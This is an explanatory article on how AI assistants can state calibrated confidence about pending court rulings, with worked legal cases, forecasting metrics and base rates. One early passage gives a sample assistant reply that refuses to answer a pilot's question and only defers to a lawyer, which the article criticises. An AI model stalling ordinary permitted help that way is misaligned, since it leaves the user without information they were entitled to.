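# How AI Assistants Should State Confidence on Questions Awaiting Court Rulings

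## What a pending ruling leaves uncertain, and how confidence is measured

People ask AI assistants legal questions that no court has yet settled, such as whether the government will refund a tariff or whether a gun ban will stand. A ruling is pending when someone has asked a court for a decision and the court has not yet given it. Until then, nobody can state the answer as fact, but lawyers, researchers and traders in prediction markets estimate how likely each outcome is, and an assistant can do the same. The hard part is making an estimate that the evidence supports and wording it so that the user can act on it. Most research on forecasting court decisions covers US courts, especially the Supreme Court, which chooses its own cases and hears very few, so the results may not apply to trial courts or other countries.

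Suppose an Alaska court has convicted a bush pilot of trying to fly beer to a village that bans alcohol. The state now wants the aircraft, and the pilot asks an assistant, "Can they keep my plane?" The answer depends on *Jouppi v. Alaska*, which the US Supreme Court heard on 1 December 2026 and has not decided. In 2012, state troopers found 72 cans of beer in a passenger's cargo aboard Kenneth Jouppi's Cessna. The trial court sentenced Jouppi to three days in jail and fined him $1,500. Alaska also demanded forfeiture, the permanent loss of the $95,000 plane to the state. *Supreme Court Weighs Alaska Aircraft Forfeiture* (Ryan, 2026) reports Jouppi's argument that taking the plane violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines.

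One bad reply to the pilot states the law as settled: "Yes. Forfeiting the aircraft is not an excessive fine." The Alaska Supreme Court did reach that conclusion about Jouppi's plane in *Jouppi v. State* (2025), but the reply omits that the U.S. Supreme Court is reviewing the judgment and may set it aside within months. A pilot who relied on the reply might hand over the plane and drop a claim worth preserving.

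The opposite failure is to refuse to answer: "This matter is before the courts, so I can't say. Please consult a lawyer." This reply contains nothing false, but it leaves out a lot that is known. Alaska's lower courts must follow the state ruling for now. The US Supreme Court should rule by the end of its term in summer 2027, according to Silverman in *Trump Admin to Defend Plane Seizure Over Beer in Supreme Court Case*. An assistant could also use the available evidence to estimate how the case may come out.

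### How a case moves through the courts

A case begins in a trial court, which establishes the facts and applies the law to them. In the federal system, the loser can normally appeal to a court of appeals, where three judges decide whether the trial court made a legal error. U.S. Courts' *Appeals*, the federal judiciary's outline of the process, describes that decision as usually the final word. The 94 federal trial districts are grouped into 12 regional circuits, each with its own court of appeals. According to U.S. Courts, a thirteenth appeals court hears particular types of cases from the whole country. Appeals courts can disagree, so federal law may differ between regions while a question stays open.

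After a case leaves the appeals courts, further review mostly requires the Supreme Court's permission. The loser asks the Court to take the case by filing a petition for a writ of certiorari, and the justices typically agree only when the legal principle is unusually important or when appeals courts have disagreed. They receive over 8,000 petitions in a typical term and grant between 60 and 80, at most 1%, according to SCOTUSblog's *Petitions We're Watching*. State cases go through the state's own courts first. The loser in a state's highest court can then petition the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, as Jouppi did.

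A disposition is what a higher court does with the judgment under review. The Judicial Learning Center, an educational organisation, explains three dispositions in plain terms: affirm, reverse and remand. Two others, vacate and dismiss, matter just as much to a forecast.

| Disposition | What happens to the judgment under review | What it would mean in *Jouppi* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affirm | It stands | Alaska may take the plane |
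| Reverse | The higher court overturns it | The ruling that allowed the forfeiture falls |
| Vacate | The higher court cancels it without putting the opposite result in its place | The forfeiture is an open question again |
| Remand | The case returns to a lower court for further work, usually after a reversal or vacatur | Alaska's judges look again at Jouppi's conduct |
| Dismiss | The higher court ends its review without answering the question, which usually leaves the judgment in force | Alaska may take the plane, and the national question stays open |

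Jouppi's case had already been through several of these. The trial court first ordered forfeiture, then decided against it because the plane had never left Fairbanks. Alaska's court of appeals reversed in 2017, holding that the statute required forfeiture. The trial judge then found the forfeiture unconstitutional. In 2022 the court of appeals vacated that ruling and remanded for more fact-finding, and in April 2025 the Alaska Supreme Court held that no more facts were necessary and that the forfeiture was lawful. An assistant that reported the latest ruling as settled law would have been out of date after nearly every new one.

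A decision's holding, the legal point it settles, can also cover less than the user hoped. On 20 July 2026 the justices agreed to decide only whether courts may weigh the gravity of an offense in the abstract or should look at what the particular defendant did (U.S. Supreme Court, *Jouppi v. Alaska*, 2026). Jouppi's lawyer asked them to reverse or vacate and let the lower courts reconsider. As Silverman points out, that outcome would prolong the litigation and would not immediately return the plane. The probability that Jouppi wins in the Supreme Court is therefore a poor guide to the probability that he gets the plane back.

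While a case continues, a judgment or new rule generally takes effect unless a court issues a stay, an order that suspends it until the case has gone further. Earlier in a case, a preliminary injunction can forbid someone to enforce a law while the trial court considers it. The challengers to Connecticut's ban on AR-15 rifles asked for a preliminary injunction, but the trial court refused and the court of appeals upheld the refusal, according to Gooding's *Supreme Court to decide whether AR-15 bans violate Second Amendment* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court's argument calendar, *For the Session Beginning November 30, 2026* (2026), lists the dispute for 2 December 2026, the day after *Jouppi*. If a Connecticut gun owner asks about the ban that week, an assistant can say firmly that it applies now, but can only estimate whether it will still apply the following summer.

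Many cases never produce the awaited ruling. The parties settle, the plaintiff drops the case, or the legislature repeals the law in dispute. The Supreme Court refuses to hear most of the cases it is asked to review, which leaves the lower court's judgment in place without endorsing its reasoning. A forecast has to include the chance that no ruling comes. If there is a 10% chance that a case ends without a ruling, and a 60% chance of reversal if the court does rule, then the chance of reversal is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

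### An undecided court and an out-of-date assistant

An assistant can be unsure about a case because the court has not decided it, or because that court or another has acted since the assistant's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. An assistant with a cutoff in June 2026 and no access to the web could have learned of the Alaska judgment of April 2025, but it would have no record that the justices took the case in July 2026. It would therefore be liable to give the pilot the flat "yes". Checking the Supreme Court's public docket, the official log of filings and orders in a case, would completely fill that gap in its knowledge.

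Research cannot remove the other uncertainty, which is how the Court will rule. By 2 December 2026, anyone could read accounts of the *Jouppi* argument. Ryan reported that Justices Gorsuch and Sotomayor questioned whether Alaska's position would leave meaningful protection against excessive forfeitures elsewhere. Chief Justice Roberts stressed the plane's role in the offense, and Justices Kagan and Kavanaugh pointed to the harm that alcohol does in isolated communities. Ford (2026), in *A Beer-Toting Pilot's Case at the Supreme Court Is Stuck on Standby*, thought the Court seemed "hung up on how to decide". Reports like these may justify raising or lowering an estimate, but they don't make the outcome certain.

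Judges decide a case before they announce the ruling, so the line between pending and decided is slightly blurred. The Judicial Learning Center explains that the three judges in a federal court of appeals vote after the argument, and that writing the opinion can then take a few weeks to several months. The outcome may already exist during that time, but nobody outside the court can look it up, so the ruling is still pending for the user.

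An assistant that tells the pilot only "I'm not sure" doesn't make clear whether its information may be out of date or the court has yet to rule, and the two call for different actions. If the information is old, the pilot should check the docket today. If the court has not ruled, checking again tomorrow will probably turn up nothing, and the pilot has to plan for both outcomes. Confusing the two becomes a bigger problem over time. Once the justices rule in *Jouppi*, an assistant without web access might still give a probability for an outcome newspapers have already reported, which is useless to the reader even if it was well founded at the cutoff.

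### Probability, calibration and discrimination

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), often written as a percentage. It must refer to an event defined clearly enough that people can later tell whether it happened, such as "The Supreme Court reverses or vacates the Alaska judgment by 31 July 2027". "Jouppi wins" is too vague because people could disagree about what counts as a win. Forecasters use resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true.

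The usual starting point is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. If a court reversed 80 of the last 100 judgments it reviewed, the base rate of reversal is 80%. (That figure is invented; real rates vary from court to court.)

Most of the vocabulary for judging probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. To check it, take all the forecasts that gave the same probability p and work out the share that came true:

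share = (number that came true) ÷ (number of forecasts at p)

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted at every level of probability, so that about 70% of the things called 70% likely happen. Meteorologists in the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research call this property "reliability".

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to what happens than to what does not. A common measure pairs every case in which the event happened with every case in which it did not:

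discrimination = (pairs in which the event that happened got the higher probability + half the ties) ÷ (all pairs)

A perfect forecaster scores 1. Someone who states the base rate every time may be perfectly calibrated but scores 0.5, the same as guessing, because every pair is a tie.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

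Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the measure in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, such as "rain" and "no rain", so for yes-or-no questions it gives twice the modern score and runs from 0 to 2. Anyone comparing scores from different publications has to check which scale each one uses.

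The score rewards honesty. Suppose the true chance of reversal is q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average and claiming certainty costs 0.30. Brier warned that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". The remaining term, q(1 − q), is the part that no honesty removes. It is the price of forecasting a ruling that could still go either way.

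### Five cases, worked through

In this example, a court reverses four of five appeals and affirms one. Ada knows only that this court reverses 80% of the time, so she gives every case an 80% chance of reversal. Ben reads the briefs and predicts the outcome of each case with 95% confidence. The last column sorts the cases as Ben does but uses less extreme probabilities.

| Case | Outcome | Ada: chance of reversal | Ben: chance of reversal | Ben, toned down |
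| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reversed | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Reversed | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Reversed | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Reversed | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Affirmed | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Discrimination | | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | | 0.160 | 0.183 | 0.106 |

Ada's squared gap is 0.04 in each of the four reversals and 0.64 in the affirmance, for a total of 0.80 and an average of 0.16 over the five cases. Ben's squared gap is 0.0025 in every case except case 4, where it is 0.9025, for a total of 0.9125 and an average of 0.183.

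Ada and Ben each favoured the right outcome in four of the five cases, so counting correct calls cannot tell them apart. Ada is calibrated, since Ada gave each case an 80% chance of reversal and 80% were reversed. But Ada's answer does not help a litigant who wants to know whether their appeal differs from the rest, because the parties in case 5 heard the same number as everyone else. Ben did distinguish case 5 from most of the others. Of the four pairs that match a reversal with the affirmance in case 5, Ben ranked three correctly and tied one, which gives 3.5 ÷ 4, or 0.875. However, Ben was overconfident, being 95% sure each time and right 80% of the time. For example, Ben told the parties in case 4 that reversal had a one-in-twenty chance, and the court reversed.

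Ben is so overconfident that someone who read nothing gets a better Brier score. Making his probabilities less extreme gives him the better score, even with no new information about any case. The correction here relies on hindsight. A real forecaster would have to learn how much to adjust from a long record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes.

A Brier score also means little unless it is compared with the score that the base rate alone would earn on the same cases. If a court reversed 95% of the time, a forecaster who always gave a 95% chance of reversal would score under 0.05 without knowing anything about the individual cases.

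Five cases also cannot show who is the better forecaster. If the court had affirmed in case 4, Ben's score would have been 0.0025 and Ada's 0.28. A single case shows even less. If an assistant puts the chance of reversal at 70% and the court affirms, the estimate could have been sound or careless.

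## Finding out what is pending and what the ruling will settle

Before forecasting a ruling, an assistant has to know whether the ruling is still pending and which rule the user must follow in the meantime. Both are matters of public record. The check goes in this order:

1. Compare today's date with the assistant's knowledge cutoff.
2. Open the docket, or search recent news if the docket is hard to reach.
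3. Find the latest order in the case and see whether a court has stayed it.
4. Work out whom that order binds. An injunction may protect only the people who sued. A federal appeals court's ruling binds the federal trial courts in its own circuit but not those elsewhere. The Supreme Court's reading of federal law binds every court in the country.
5. Tell the user which rule applies to them today, and give the date of the check.

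An assistant with no web access can't check beyond comparing the dates, but it can still tell the user its training cutoff, the name of the case and where to look.

Language models often get current law wrong when they answer from memory. For *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked several models about randomly chosen federal cases and compared the answers with court records. The models gave false answers at least 58% of the time. They also tended to accept false premises, for example when asked why a judge had dissented in a case where that judge had not.

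Access to a legal database reduced errors but did not eliminate them. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues asked over 200 questions of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters research products that retrieve real documents before answering. Depending on the product, 17% to 33% of the answers were false or cited a source that did not support them. One product presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. Another accepted a user's mistaken belief that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage.

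Both teams tested products from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved so much since then that the percentages don't show how well an assistant performs in December 2026. The kinds of mistake are still worth checking for, because a better model's search can still return a page that was accurate when it was written but is wrong now.

### An order that never took effect

In Executive Order 14160, signed on 20 January 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop recognising children born in the United States as citizens if their mother was in the country unlawfully or temporarily and their father was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Suppose a woman on a student visa, married to another foreign student, asks an assistant on 1 May 2026 whether the baby she expects in August will be a citizen.

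In *Trump v. CASA*, the best-known ruling at that point, the Supreme Court partly stayed the injunctions that had blocked the order nationwide. The justices did not decide whether the order was lawful in that ruling, issued on 27 June 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration* explains that the dispute was over whether trial courts may issue nationwide injunctions at all. She could easily have mistaken the ruling for a win for the order.

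Two weeks later Joseph Laplante, a federal judge in New Hampshire, blocked the order in another way. He certified a class action on behalf of all the children the order would affect and barred the government from applying it to them. According to Just Security, a legal affairs site, he delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could appeal. The government did not appeal in that time, and the injunction took effect on 17 July 2025.

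An assistant answering in May 2026 could have found most of this in the Congressional Research Service's *Birthright Citizenship* (2026), a status update dated 3 April. It lists the main lawsuits, the court orders in each and the people those orders protect. One injunction in Massachusetts covered only the individuals who had sued and the members of certain associations, so it might not have helped the student. The New Hampshire class included every child born on or after 20 February 2025 who fitted the executive order's categories, which would include hers. The update mentions that three federal agencies had already published guidance on how they would carry out the executive order if the courts allowed it. An assistant that read only that guidance could have mistaken it for the rule in force.

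So the answer to "is it in force?" was a firm no. Wofsy, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said that "right now" the injunction protected every affected child, and that the legal fight was "far from over". An assistant could copy this wording, but it would need to add a date to "right now".

It was not certain whether the order would survive, but the evidence strongly suggested it would not. Every court that had considered the order's legality had ruled against it, and on 10 June the forecasting company FutureSearch called it "highly improbable" that the order would take effect before August. The student still had reason to ask about the remaining chance. The Supreme Court had heard the case, *Trump v. Barbara*, on 1 April and would probably rule by early July, so the rule could change before the birth.

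On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the injunction against the birthright citizenship order. NPR's *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship on constitutional grounds* describes a 6–3 opinion by Chief Justice Roberts, which is right about the result but leaves out a split over the reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) explains that five justices held that the order violated the Fourteenth Amendment, while Justice Kavanaugh agreed only that it violated a federal statute, which he thought Congress could amend.

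The order's defeat was therefore more secure than the reason for it. If one of the five had joined the dissenters, the order would still have failed by five votes to four, but without a majority for the constitutional ground. Congress might then have tried to pass the same policy as a statute. Overriding the actual ruling would take a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Schramm (2026), in *How did Trump do in the most recent U.S. Supreme Court term?*, considered the government's loss "largely expected" and the closeness of the constitutional vote perhaps the biggest surprise. A well-informed assistant could have been very confident about the result and much less confident about the legal ground for it.

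### What "this is illegal" can mean

Someone who reads that the citizenship order "is illegal" could take this to mean that a court has blocked the order, that its challengers have the better legal argument, or that the Supreme Court will strike it down. In May 2026 an assistant could have defended all three claims, so failing to distinguish them did little harm. In other cases, only some of them may be true. Connecticut's rifle ban is in force while the justices consider whether it is constitutional, and a lawyer might think the challengers have the better argument and still expect them to lose.

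Legal philosophers have argued for over a century about whether the law on a question is anything more than what the courts will probably do. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, came close to saying that it isn't. He advised students to look at law as a "bad man" would, who doesn't care about morality and only wants to know what the courts will do to him. By the law, Holmes meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, someone who says "this is illegal" before a ruling is making a forecast, which should come with a probability and is wrong if the court rules the other way.

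The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a judge cannot see it this way. A judge who asks whether an order is lawful is looking for a rule that gives them a reason to decide one way, not trying to predict their own decision. Hart compared a court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer can make a mistake, and players who keep count themselves are applying the scoring rule rather than predicting the scorer.

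Hart also thought legal rules have a clear core and a doubtful edge, where judges must choose and so make new law. For conduct within the core, "this is illegal" can be true before any court has ruled. At the edge there is no law yet for the sentence to describe, so it would be more accurate to say the law leaves the question open.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued, in the article *Hard Cases* (1975) and in later books, that the parties to a hard case already have rights, and that the judge's job is to discover them by asking which principles best fit and justify the earlier decisions. In his view, the law has a right answer even if good lawyers disagree about it and nobody can prove it. "This is illegal" may then be true before the ruling, and it may stay true if the court gets the case wrong. But anyone who says so is offering an interpretation and should give the argument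 for it.

An assistant does not need to take sides here if it avoids the bare sentence. It can tell the Connecticut gun owner that the ban applies today, that one side has the stronger argument and why, or that the Court will probably rule a certain way. The first claim requires a docket, the second requires legal reasoning, and the third requires some knowledge of how these judges tend to decide. Most people who ask about a pending case, like Holmes's bad man, want to know what will happen to them, so they will usually want the rule in force and the forecast before the legal argument. A law student or a campaigner may want the argument most.

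### *Chatrie v. United States*

A forecast can correctly predict who will win a case without answering the user's question. The Supreme Court's decision on geofence warrants, issued one day before the citizenship ruling, is an example. A geofence warrant orders a company to hand over data about the phones that were inside a marked area around the time of a crime. Police in Virginia obtained one in June 2019 after a man robbed a credit union. They had learned little about the robber except that he seemed to be talking on a phone.

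The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how the warrant worked. Google first supplied anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union, from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after. The police picked out some of those phones, and Google supplied two hours of location data for them, both inside and outside the area. The police then shortened the list again, and Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The police did not go back to a judge between the steps.

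The courts gave several answers on whether the search was lawful. The trial judge found that the warrant "plainly" violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Holmes's definition fits this ruling awkwardly, since the judge called the search unlawful but let the prosecution use the results. Chatrie pleaded guilty while keeping the right to appeal, and was sentenced to 141 months in prison, according to the federal defenders' summary *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026).

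In 2024 a panel of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that no search had taken place because Chatrie had voluntarily shared his location with Google. That November the full court agreed to rehear the case and cancelled the panel's decision. An assistant with an October 2024 cutoff would have missed this change. In April 2025 the full court upheld the trial judge's decision in one sentence. Its members split seven to seven on whether there had been a search, and the fifteenth judge relied on good faith alone.

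On 16 January 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. Its docket, *Okello T. Chatrie, Petitioner v. United States* (2025), records that the justices granted review "limited to Question 1", whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that they declined a second question, whether courts should exclude the evidence. Anyone who read the docket could therefore see, five months before the ruling, that even a win for Chatrie would probably not get the evidence thrown out immediately.

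The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) tested three AI products for lawyers on the case: Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, Harvey, and LexisNexis's Protégé. The testers gave each product the same briefs, part of the case record, the argument transcript, and a prompt requesting every justice's vote and a draft majority opinion. They published the test on 17 June, before the ruling, to avoid leakage, which occurs when a forecaster receives information about the outcome that it is not supposed to have.

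All three products predicted that the Court would reverse, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. They did so even though fourteen of the fifteen appeals judges had voted the other way and Kerr (2026), in *A Few Thoughts on the Chatrie Oral Argument*, had called the hearing "a good morning for the government".

The Court ruled 6–3 for Chatrie on 29 June. Each product had correctly predicted the votes of eight of the nine justices. The two that predicted 5–4 were wrong about Justice Kavanaugh, and the one that predicted 7–2 was wrong about Justice Barrett. They also got some of the reasoning right. For example, all three predicted that Justice Gorsuch would stress property rights, and Gorsuch wrote that Chatrie's location records were his personal property.

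They did less well on what the ruling would settle. The testers thought the predictions, as a group, pointed to a decision requiring more supervision by judges, especially at the later steps of the warrant. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that those steps were unconstitutional, but the majority held only that the police had carried out a search, because people reasonably expect their phones' location records to be private. It left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. The Court also vacated the judgment rather than reversing it, so the prediction "reverse" would fail under strict resolution criteria and pass under criteria that count either disposition as a win.

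This is weak evidence that the products can forecast, as the testers stressed, because they used one case and one prompt and ran each product once. The agreement between the three products is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all worked from the same documents. The testers asked each product to rate its confidence as high, medium or low, but the ratings are not in the article.

Chatrie may gain nothing from his victory. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a post on the University of North Carolina's NC Criminal Law blog, predicts that the good-faith exception "will almost certainly be deemed to apply", which would keep the evidence in the case. Justice Alito made the same point in dissent.

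The wider question is also still pending in other courts. The day after the ruling, the justices sent two more geofence cases back for reconsideration (Mealey's, *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings*, 2026). In October, Mealey's reported that the Fourth Circuit had scheduled a new argument in Chatrie's own case (*4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026). Meanwhile, the answer depends on where the user lives. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2024 that a similar warrant was unconstitutional, although it too admitted the evidence on good-faith grounds.

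### Splitting the question

A forecast in June that Chatrie would probably win gave no reason to think that geofence warrants were about to become illegal or that Chatrie might soon go free, but a user who heard it could have concluded either. An assistant can prevent this kind of misreading by splitting a question about a pending case into five parts and answering the ones that matter to the user.

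| Part | What it asks | *Trump v. Barbara* | *Chatrie v. United States* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | What happens to the judgment under review? | Affirmed | Vacated and remanded |
| Ground | What legal reason does the court give? | The order violates the Fourteenth Amendment | Obtaining the location records was a search |
| Scope | Which other people and situations does the ruling cover? | Nearly all children born in the United States | Probably location data from other companies' apps; the ruling does not settle which warrants are valid |
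| Remedy | What does the winner get? | The injunction stays in place | A new hearing in the Fourth Circuit, and probably no change to the conviction |
| Date | When does the ruling come, and does it end the matter? | 30 June 2026; it settles the order's legality | 29 June 2026; the dispute over the warrant continues |

The parts need separate probabilities because the user may need several things to go right. Take a defendant in another case who, in mid-June 2026, wanted to know whether a court would throw out geofence evidence obtained in the same way. The Supreme Court would have to find that such requests are searches. A court would then have to find the warrant invalid, and after that it would have to reject the good-faith argument. Suppose that the chances were 80% for the first finding, 50% for the second if the first came about, and 5% for the third if both did. (All three figures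 are invented, although 15 of the 16 lower-court judges in *Chatrie* had declined to exclude the evidence, which suggests a low number for the last.) The chance of getting the evidence excluded is then

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.02

or 2%. An assistant that told this defendant "about 80%" would have given a fair estimate of the Supreme Court's ruling and a figure 40 times too high for the question the defendant was asking. An importer who asks about a tariff refund has the same problem, since a ruling that a tariff is unlawful does not by itself say who gets money back or when.

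Few users want all five answers. If a phone owner asks in December 2026 whether police normally need a warrant to get location data from a coffee chain's app, the question is about scope, and an assistant can answer fairly confidently. NC Criminal Law uses Starbucks as its example and suggests that the ruling would apply. If a detective asks how to write a valid geofence warrant, then before offering any forecast, the assistant should say that the Supreme Court left that question open. If the detective works in Texas, the assistant should add that the Fifth Circuit has already rejected one such warrant.

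The date part also determines when the assistant has to look again. Before 29 June 2026, the relevant docket was the Supreme Court's. Someone who kept watching only that docket afterwards would see a closed case and miss that the Fourth Circuit was preparing to hear the part the justices had not decided.

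## Starting from base rates and statistical forecasts

Once an assistant knows which ruling a question depends on, it can start from a base rate. Forecasters call the group of similar cases used to calculate that rate a reference class. Every case belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates can differ widely.

Suppose a company has just lost in a federal court of appeals and asks whether the Supreme Court will overturn the judgment. The Harvard Law Review counts the Court's decisions every year, and its figures for October Term 2024 (OT2024), which began in autumn 2024 and ended the next summer, appear in *The Statistics* (2025). The justices granted full review to 64 of the 1,369 petitions from parties who had paid the filing fee, or 4.7%. They reversed or vacated 44 of the 59 judgments that they reviewed on certiorari and decided with a full opinion, or 75%. When the company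 asks, its chance of winning after full review is therefore about

0.047 × 0.75 = 0.035

or 3.5%. If the justices then take the case, the estimate rises to 75%, although the facts and the law are the same as before. An assistant that knew only that the Court overturns three-quarters of the judgments it reviews could give the company a figure twenty times too high. For people too poor to pay the fee, the chance is smaller still. The justices granted 4 of their 2,652 petitions.

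### Choosing a reference class

The reference class should match the case's stage and the event the user cares about. In OT2024 the justices also vacated 73 judgments in short orders without a full opinion, as they later did with two geofence cases after *Chatrie*. If those orders count, the Court overturned 117 of 132 judgments, or 89%.

For a party waiting for a full decision, the relevant group also includes three cases that the justices dismissed after agreeing to hear them, and one in which they split evenly and so left the judgment in place. Adding these four to the 59 makes 63 cases, and the justices overturned the lower court's judgment in 44 of them, or 70%. All three percentages are correct for the same term, but 70% is the best starting point for someone in Jouppi's position.

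It is tempting to keep narrowing the class until every case in it closely resembles the user's. According to SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025), the Court reversed 100% of the cases from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, and 77% of those from the Fifth. But only four cases came from the Ninth Circuit that term, so the 100% is nearly worthless as a forecast. One remedy is to blend the narrow rate with a wider one:

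estimate = (r + m × b) ÷ (n + m)

Here r is the number of reversals in the narrow class, n is the number of cases in it, and b is the base rate in the wider class. The forecaster chooses m, which is the weight of the wider rate, counted in cases. By the count in Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court cases, October term 2026-2027*, the Court overturned 891 of the 1,250 decisions it reviewed between 2007 and February 2026, or 71%. With m set at 20, the Ninth Circuit's four out of four becomes (4 + 14.2) ÷ 24, or 76%. (Twenty is an arbitrary weight. A forecaster can look for the one that would have worked best in earlier terms.)

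*Jouppi* comes from a state court, and in OT2024 the justices reversed all three state judgments on which they gave a full opinion. The same formula turns three out of three into 75%. Allowing for a dismissal or an even split lowers that to about 70%, a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the Court overturns the Alaska judgment, before the assistant reads the briefs.

Who files a petition can matter more than which court ruled on the case below. Supreme Court Report, an independent website that estimates every pending petition's chance of review, used a base rate of 4.1% for paid petitions in September 2026. It gave a chance of more than 70% to a federal government petition about who may serve as an acting official. Federal agencies and officials had filed seven of the ten pending petitions that it rated most likely to be granted. The 4.1% base rate would badly mislead a user opposing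 one of those petitions.

Rates also go out of date when a court changes its procedure. Under its old rules, the Texas Supreme Court granted about half of the petitions that had reached full briefing, according to SCOTXblog's *What Were the Odds* (2026). By June 2026, the court had granted only three under its new rules and seemed to be holding many others for later. Three grants are too few to estimate a new rate, and the old one may no longer apply.

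### Why some courts reverse so often

The US Supreme Court reverses often because it chooses its cases. If the justices think a lower court got the law right, they can usually let its judgment stand, so they mostly take cases whose results they doubt. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes*, mentions the theory that the justices have more to gain by overturning a decision than by upholding it. The Texas Supreme Court also picks most of its cases, and its reversal rate in Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics* is almost the same as the US Supreme Court's.

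The federal courts of appeals can't choose which appeals to hear, so many weak ones reach them. According to the judiciary's yearly statistics, they have generally reversed in fewer than one appeal in ten. The claims "appeals courts usually reverse" and "appeals courts rarely reverse" may both be true of different courts.

Filtering can also happen inside a court. The European Court of Human Rights has found at least one violation in more than four-fifths of its judgments, but it rejects most applications before judgment. The high figure therefore overstates a new applicant's chances.

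Requests for emergency relief, such as a stay, need a separate reference class. The full US Supreme Court ruled on 140 of them in October Term 2024 and granted 31, according to *Closing the Book on OT2024* (2025). If a user asks whether the justices will suspend a ban while a case continues, this 22% rate is more relevant than any reversal rate, though it covers very different kinds of requests.

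Even courts that apply the same law can have different rates. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) covers French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. The Paris court placed 16% of children with the father, and the Caen court placed 26%, each in more than 1,500 rulings. The difference may come from the judges or the families, and the rates alone don't show which. A father in Caen estimating his chances should still start from the Caen figure.

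| Court and type of case | Period | Outcome | Base rate | Count from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Supreme Court, paid petitions | OT2024 | Review granted | 4.7% | *The Statistics* |
| US Supreme Court, unpaid petitions | OT2024 | Review granted | 0.2% | *The Statistics* |
| US Supreme Court, emergency applications | OT2024 | Relief granted | 22% | *Closing the Book on OT2024* |
| US Supreme Court, full opinions | OT2024 | Reversed or vacated | 75% | *The Statistics* |
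| Texas Supreme Court, argued cases | 2025–26 | Reversed | 76% | Gibson Dunn |
| French appeal courts, child's residence | 2007–2017 | Child lives with mother | 67% | Zambrano |

A forecaster should not rely too heavily on the latest term either. *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* (Overley, 2026) reported that the justices found fault with the federal appeals courts less often in OT2025. For a case pending in December 2026, the average rate since 2007 is a safer starting point than the 75% rate from OT2024.

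### Why disputes that reach a judge tend to be close

The parties also filter cases by settling some and litigating others. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, explains how this affects the mix of cases that remain.

Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. The plaintiff thinks the chance of winning is 70%, so going to trial is worth $70,000 minus $15,000, and any offer above $55,000 is better. If the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 50%, the defendant expects to lose $50,000 plus $15,000 and will pay up to $65,000. They can settle anywhere between the two figures. But if the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 30%, the most the defendant will pay is $45,000, and no settlement suits both sides. They go to trial when

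(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × amount at stake > what both sides save by settling

In this example, settling saves the parties $30,000, so they settle if the gap is 20 points, which is worth $20,000, but litigate if it is 40 points, which is worth $40,000.

The two sides' predictions are most likely to differ widely when the facts lie close to the legal line. Both sides make mistakes in judging their case, but if a driver was plainly drunk, even a large mistake leaves them agreeing about who will win. If the driver was slightly over the speed limit on a wet road, small mistakes in opposite directions can make each side expect victory. Trials therefore come mostly from close cases, and Priest and Klein argued that plaintiffs should win about half of them, whether the legal rule is generous or strict.

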